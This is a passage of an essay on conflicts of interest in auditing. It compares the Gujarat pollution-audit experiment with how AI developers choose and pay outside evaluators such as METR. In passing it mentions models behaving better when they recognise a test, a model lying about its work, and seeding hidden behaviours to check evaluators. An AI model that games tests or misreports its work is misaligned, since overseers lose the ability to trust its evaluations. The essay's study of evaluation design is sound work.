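The employer can reduce the problem by separating questions of fact from matters of opinion. A second checker can settle whether a medical answer gives the right dose. If evaluators disagree about whether its tone is reassuring, the employer could record the full range of scores without penalising anyone. Many judgements combine fact and opinion. The specialists who scored Anthropic's model from 0 to 4 were judging both what it said and how much that would help someone. In such cases a reviewer can check the facts an evaluator relied on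 and whether she ran the tests she listed, and leave the final score to her.

### The cost of watching people work

Some employers watch the work instead of rechecking the result. Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see every production line. He placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and almost nobody in the factory knew who they were.

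Their colleagues taught them what they called a "ton of little tricks" that made the work faster, easier or safer, and told them to stop using the tricks whenever a manager came into view. The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so the tricks earned them nothing extra. They hid the tricks because explaining an improvement to managers took time and could get them into trouble, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. When reporting is slow or risky, people can hold back good news as well as bad.

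Bernstein then returned and, at a worker's suggestion, surrounded two randomly chosen lines with curtains for a five-month experiment. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so four groups worked behind curtains and 28 didn't. Output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour. Output on the other lines stayed at about 218 or 219. The night shift believed the curtains were there for the day shift, so its improvement was probably not a response to feeling studied. Workers said the curtains let them fix small problems at once, try out ideas and avoid interruptions.

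The size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines were behind curtains. The workers had privacy in how they worked, but managers still tracked output and quality by computer.

Workers also hid less benign practices. One student's colleagues tried to teach her to inspect two phones at a time, which she believed was against the rules. The man who filled in one line's hourly output board always wrote 240, the target, without looking at the computer's count. When a student asked about the figures, he said managers would come over to complain if they didn't match the target. The board's constant visibility encouraged this concealment.

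An AI vendor that records its raters' screens may have the same experience. Raters can defeat a time log by waiting before they submit, which doesn't improve their ratings. More privacy might let them find better ways to work. But a factory can test whether a phone works, while a rating looks the same whether or not the rater read the answer, so a vendor that stops watching its raters would need to recheck more of their ratings.

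## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An employer rechecks its workers' output because it wants to find their mistakes, but a company that hires someone to examine its own product may not want to know about the defects, or at least may not want anyone else to know. If the company also chooses the examiner, it can pick one that is unlikely to report problems.

An outside firm that evaluates AI models for a flat fee can still lose money by criticizing a developer. If keeping the developer as a client is worth $200,000 to the firm, and a critical report makes it 10 percentage points more likely to lose that client, criticism costs the firm $20,000 on average. If exposure as dishonest would cost it $1 million in lost business, the firm gains by softening the report if the chance of exposure is below 2%. The firm faces the $20,000 expected loss even if the developer never threatens it, but would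 not face it if someone else chose the evaluator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of this idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

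*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system whose written rules were strict. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

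Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the regulator wasn't following them up, and lost.

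Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
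- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

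### Figures just under the limit

At the plants that hired their own auditors, 56% of backcheck readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors reported that about 85% were. They had therefore falsely passed about 29% of readings. Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to around 5%.

The figures for suspended particles, a type of air pollution, reveal how auditors arrived at their numbers.

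| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plant hired the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In backchecks | 19% | 14% |

The backchecks showed that the cluster of readings just under the limit came from false reporting, not from plants doing just enough to pass, as the restaurants did to get an A. In the backchecks, 59% of particle readings at the ordinary plants were over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who wants to protect a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors had probably written down a safe figure without measuring anything. The table shows that this concealment continued under the new rules, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the backchecks found.

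### The same firms in both groups

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it.

These firms knew how to measure pollution, but whether they reported it truthfully depended on whom they were working for. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. Greater financial security or nervousness about being studied doesn't explain the change either, since both should have affected the auditors' reports at every plant.

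This evidence has two limitations. A firm may employ several teams, so the comparison doesn't follow individual auditors. When the researchers compared each firm's readings directly with the backchecks, they also found an improvement, but it was less certain (*p* = 0.12), partly because they had far fewer readings.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11.

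The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Those plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

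### Four changes at once

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. With backchecks but no random assignment, an auditor who hoped to be rehired would have a reason to be lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would still have a reason to skip it.

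The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. The fee was still a fixed sum per plant, so auditors could save money by skipping measurements, though the risk of a backcheck made that less attractive.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker because it comes from comparisons that the researchers didn't randomise. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, interrupting a steady decline. Once a firm had received a backcheck at a plant that had hired it, its reports from such plants became more accurate, presumably because it realised that the colleges might check any of them. Anyone who adopts only a lottery, or only a flat fee, can't assume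 that it would cut false passes by 80%.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

AI developers mostly invite their own evaluators. OpenAI describes its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to compensate every outside assessor with money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. No payment depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check facts.

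A fixed fee removes the most direct reason to please the client. American credit rating agencies are often paid by the companies they rate, and in 2008 they accepted a similar rule in an agreement with New York's attorney general that required payment up front. But a flat fee doesn't remove the hope of being hired again. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake.

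Control over publication may matter more than the fee. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, its confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. Under one excerpt, researchers can publish results from the generally available version of a model, but they need written approval to publish results from versions OpenAI never released. If a tester finds that a model lies about its work and OpenAI retrains it before launch, the tester needs OpenAI's permission to describe the fault, because the faulty version was never released.

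OpenAI has good reasons for some control over what evaluators publish, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help an attacker and an evaluator can misunderstand a result. The company lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular among those published after its review. It also asked outside experts to review how it had tested gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. It made their objections harder to hide by publishing which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

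Readers see only the reports that a developer approves. Suppose outside evaluators write ten reports, four of them harsh, and developers block two of the harsh ones. Readers then see eight reports, and 25% of them are harsh instead of 40%. Evaluators could correct this impression if they had the right to say that a developer had blocked a report.

Public funding would solve only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer's fee, but it still had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

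### METR and Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence of what an evaluator can say about a company that controls its access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text and other material. Anthropic revised its report, and METR published its reviews of both versions with a list of the differences. In May, METR (2026) did the same with its review of the company's claims about automated research. Readers can compare the texts to check whether METR softened its criticism after talking to Anthropic.

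The October review was a harder test of METR's independence because the terms were worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company hadn't intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

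Anthropic removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. An evaluator can therefore publish serious criticism even when the developer has the power to stop it.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Readers of the public version cannot check that judgment against the examples.

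A single case also can't show how often evaluators withhold criticism. METR is well known and would damage its reputation by going easy on a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for more outside scrutiny the month before, so a veto would have been embarrassing. Since METR agreed that the risk was low, its criticism didn't block a product release. A small firm with one large client that is launching a product next week would be in a much weaker position.

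### More access, less evidence in public

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-person team from METR almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have. It also provided computers and workspace, and gave up any veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people from the outside evaluator METR staff-like access, with no veto over publication of risk analysis").

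On November 5, METR published two pieces of work based on high-level access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it considered had been low, but it thought they might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The other piece examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier with Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

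Anthropic could still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

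METR saw far more in this assessment than it had for the October 20 review, but outsiders could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. Still, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

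Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part voluntarily in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risks of AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated in the report that, apart from the exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement puts little burden on a developer and makes it much harder to remove information without telling readers.

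Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent nor large enough, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as the company allows. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

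Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is weak here because a bank can't choose its regulator or send the supervisor home. The critical reviews that came out after Gyges wrote in September count against the idea that METR would be too close to Anthropic to embarrass it, but they don't address the objection that Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR also can't make Anthropic do anything, though it can inform the public.

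### Auditors by the end of the year

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 they signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. On December 3 the White House announced that each company had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance.

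Since the companies do the hiring, each will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as the ordinary plants in Gujarat did. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Her example is a firm that assesses safety controls it helped design, or accepts a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers could then mistake a limited report for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of their work. The accord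 does leave these questions open, though Desai would gain from stricter rules because she runs a company that sells this kind of assessment.

The Gujarat audits suggest that, of her proposals, independent review would matter more than qualifications. Auditors there already had to meet technical standards and rotate between clients, and they could lose their licence, yet they falsely passed 29% of readings. Qualifications ensure that an auditor can find a problem, but give no reason to report it. Independent review is closer to the backchecks, but Duflo and colleagues argue that backchecks are a weak incentive while the auditor still wants the same client to hire it again.

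### Drawing evaluators by lot

In an AI version of the reform, developers could pay into a common fund, an independent body could keep a list of approved evaluators, and a lottery could decide who tests each new model. If one of ten evaluators on the list were lenient, a developer with a free choice could hire that one every time, but under a lottery it would get that evaluator only 10% of the time. The other nine would also have nothing to gain by becoming more lenient.

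The list might be much shorter than ten. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that measured the same few pollutants at every plant, whereas few organisations can judge whether a model could help design a virus. If one of three evaluators on the list were lenient, the developer would draw that one a third of the time. Assigned evaluators would also have to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. A longer assignment makes better use of scarce experts, but gives them more time to become friends with the people they are evaluating.

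Developers will also object to letting outsiders see unreleased models. This concern is reasonable, since a stolen model could do great harm, and an evaluator that tests one company's system may later test a rival's. The body running the lottery could let a developer reject a limited number of evaluators on security grounds. In the list of ten, a developer that rejects three strict evaluators raises its chance of drawing the lenient one from 10% to 14%. If it can reject nine, it can again choose its own evaluator. In the list of three, a single rejection raises the chance to 50%, so a short list allows hardly any rejections. Evaluators could also work on the developer's own computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

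The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 a plant, including new pollution equipment, and brought benefits of perhaps $7,300, although Duflo and colleagues describe these figures as far from definitive. AI evaluations cost far more, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm they prevent. The researchers raised the money in Gujarat themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how companies would react to a levy. Desai worries that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers. A levy based on revenue would mostly avoid this, because a small company would pay less than its evaluation costs.

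The hardest question may be who runs the pool. In Gujarat, the researchers, who had no stake in any plant, assigned the auditors. A permanent body would attract lobbying. Developers that fund it might press for low fees or a narrow list of tests, and evaluators already in the pool would want to keep competitors out. If a government ran the pool, it might be lenient with companies it regarded as national champions.

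Secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the US government was keeping its framework for reviewing advanced models confidential, and argued that the public must be able to oversee the reviewers. A pool could keep its test results private for a time and still publish its list of evaluators, its fees, every assignment and every rejection. Someone outside the pool should also do the backchecks. The colleges that did them in Gujarat held a different class of licence and never competed for the audits they checked. Duflo and colleagues warn that even these colleges might eventually collude with auditors.

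### Without a meter

Unlike pollution, the danger of an AI model often has no true value that a second person can measure. This makes some parts of the Gujarat reform much harder to apply to AI evaluation than others.

Random assignment and flat fees remove the reward for pleasing a client, whatever the auditor is assessing, so they don't depend on instrument readings. But they do require guaranteed access. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. An AI developer that controls access can still punish a strict evaluator, for example by allowing only three days and a restricted connection. The pool's rules would have to fix the time, computing power and information that every evaluator receives.

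Backchecks also work for any AI test that a second evaluator can repeat. She can rerun a fifth of the automated tests, compare the scores and read the logs to check whether the first evaluator ran the reported tests. This is easier in one respect than backchecking plants in Gujarat, whose emissions could change in the ten days between the audit and the backcheck. A saved copy of a model stays the same, and repeated runs will average out most of the random variation in its answers. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, just as the plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters that day. A backcheck that uses the same test will then confirm the misleading result.

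Paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because honest experts can disagree about how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic's three chemists did. A pool could reward evaluators for reproducible scores and complete records, and pay them a flat fee for interpreting the results.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that might partly replace the meter. The employer secretly changes something at random and pays the monitor for reporting the change. Duflo and colleagues preferred backchecks because pollution already varied on its own. In AI evaluation, the change would be a seeded defect, such as a hidden behaviour in one of several copies of a model. Whoever runs the pool would then know the right answer for at least that defect.

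The small number of reports is another obstacle. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 readings from audit reports, enough to see a cluster just under the limit. Only a handful of companies release the most advanced models, so a lenient evaluator might complete just two or three reports, too few to reveal a pattern. Whoever runs the pool would have to examine each report closely instead of waiting for one.

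Finally, an honest report needs a reader who can act on it. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants most at risk of losing power reduced their pollution. Under the White House accord, a committee of the company's own board will review compliance. If an auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a launch, the directors who decide what to do will also be responsible for the company's profits.
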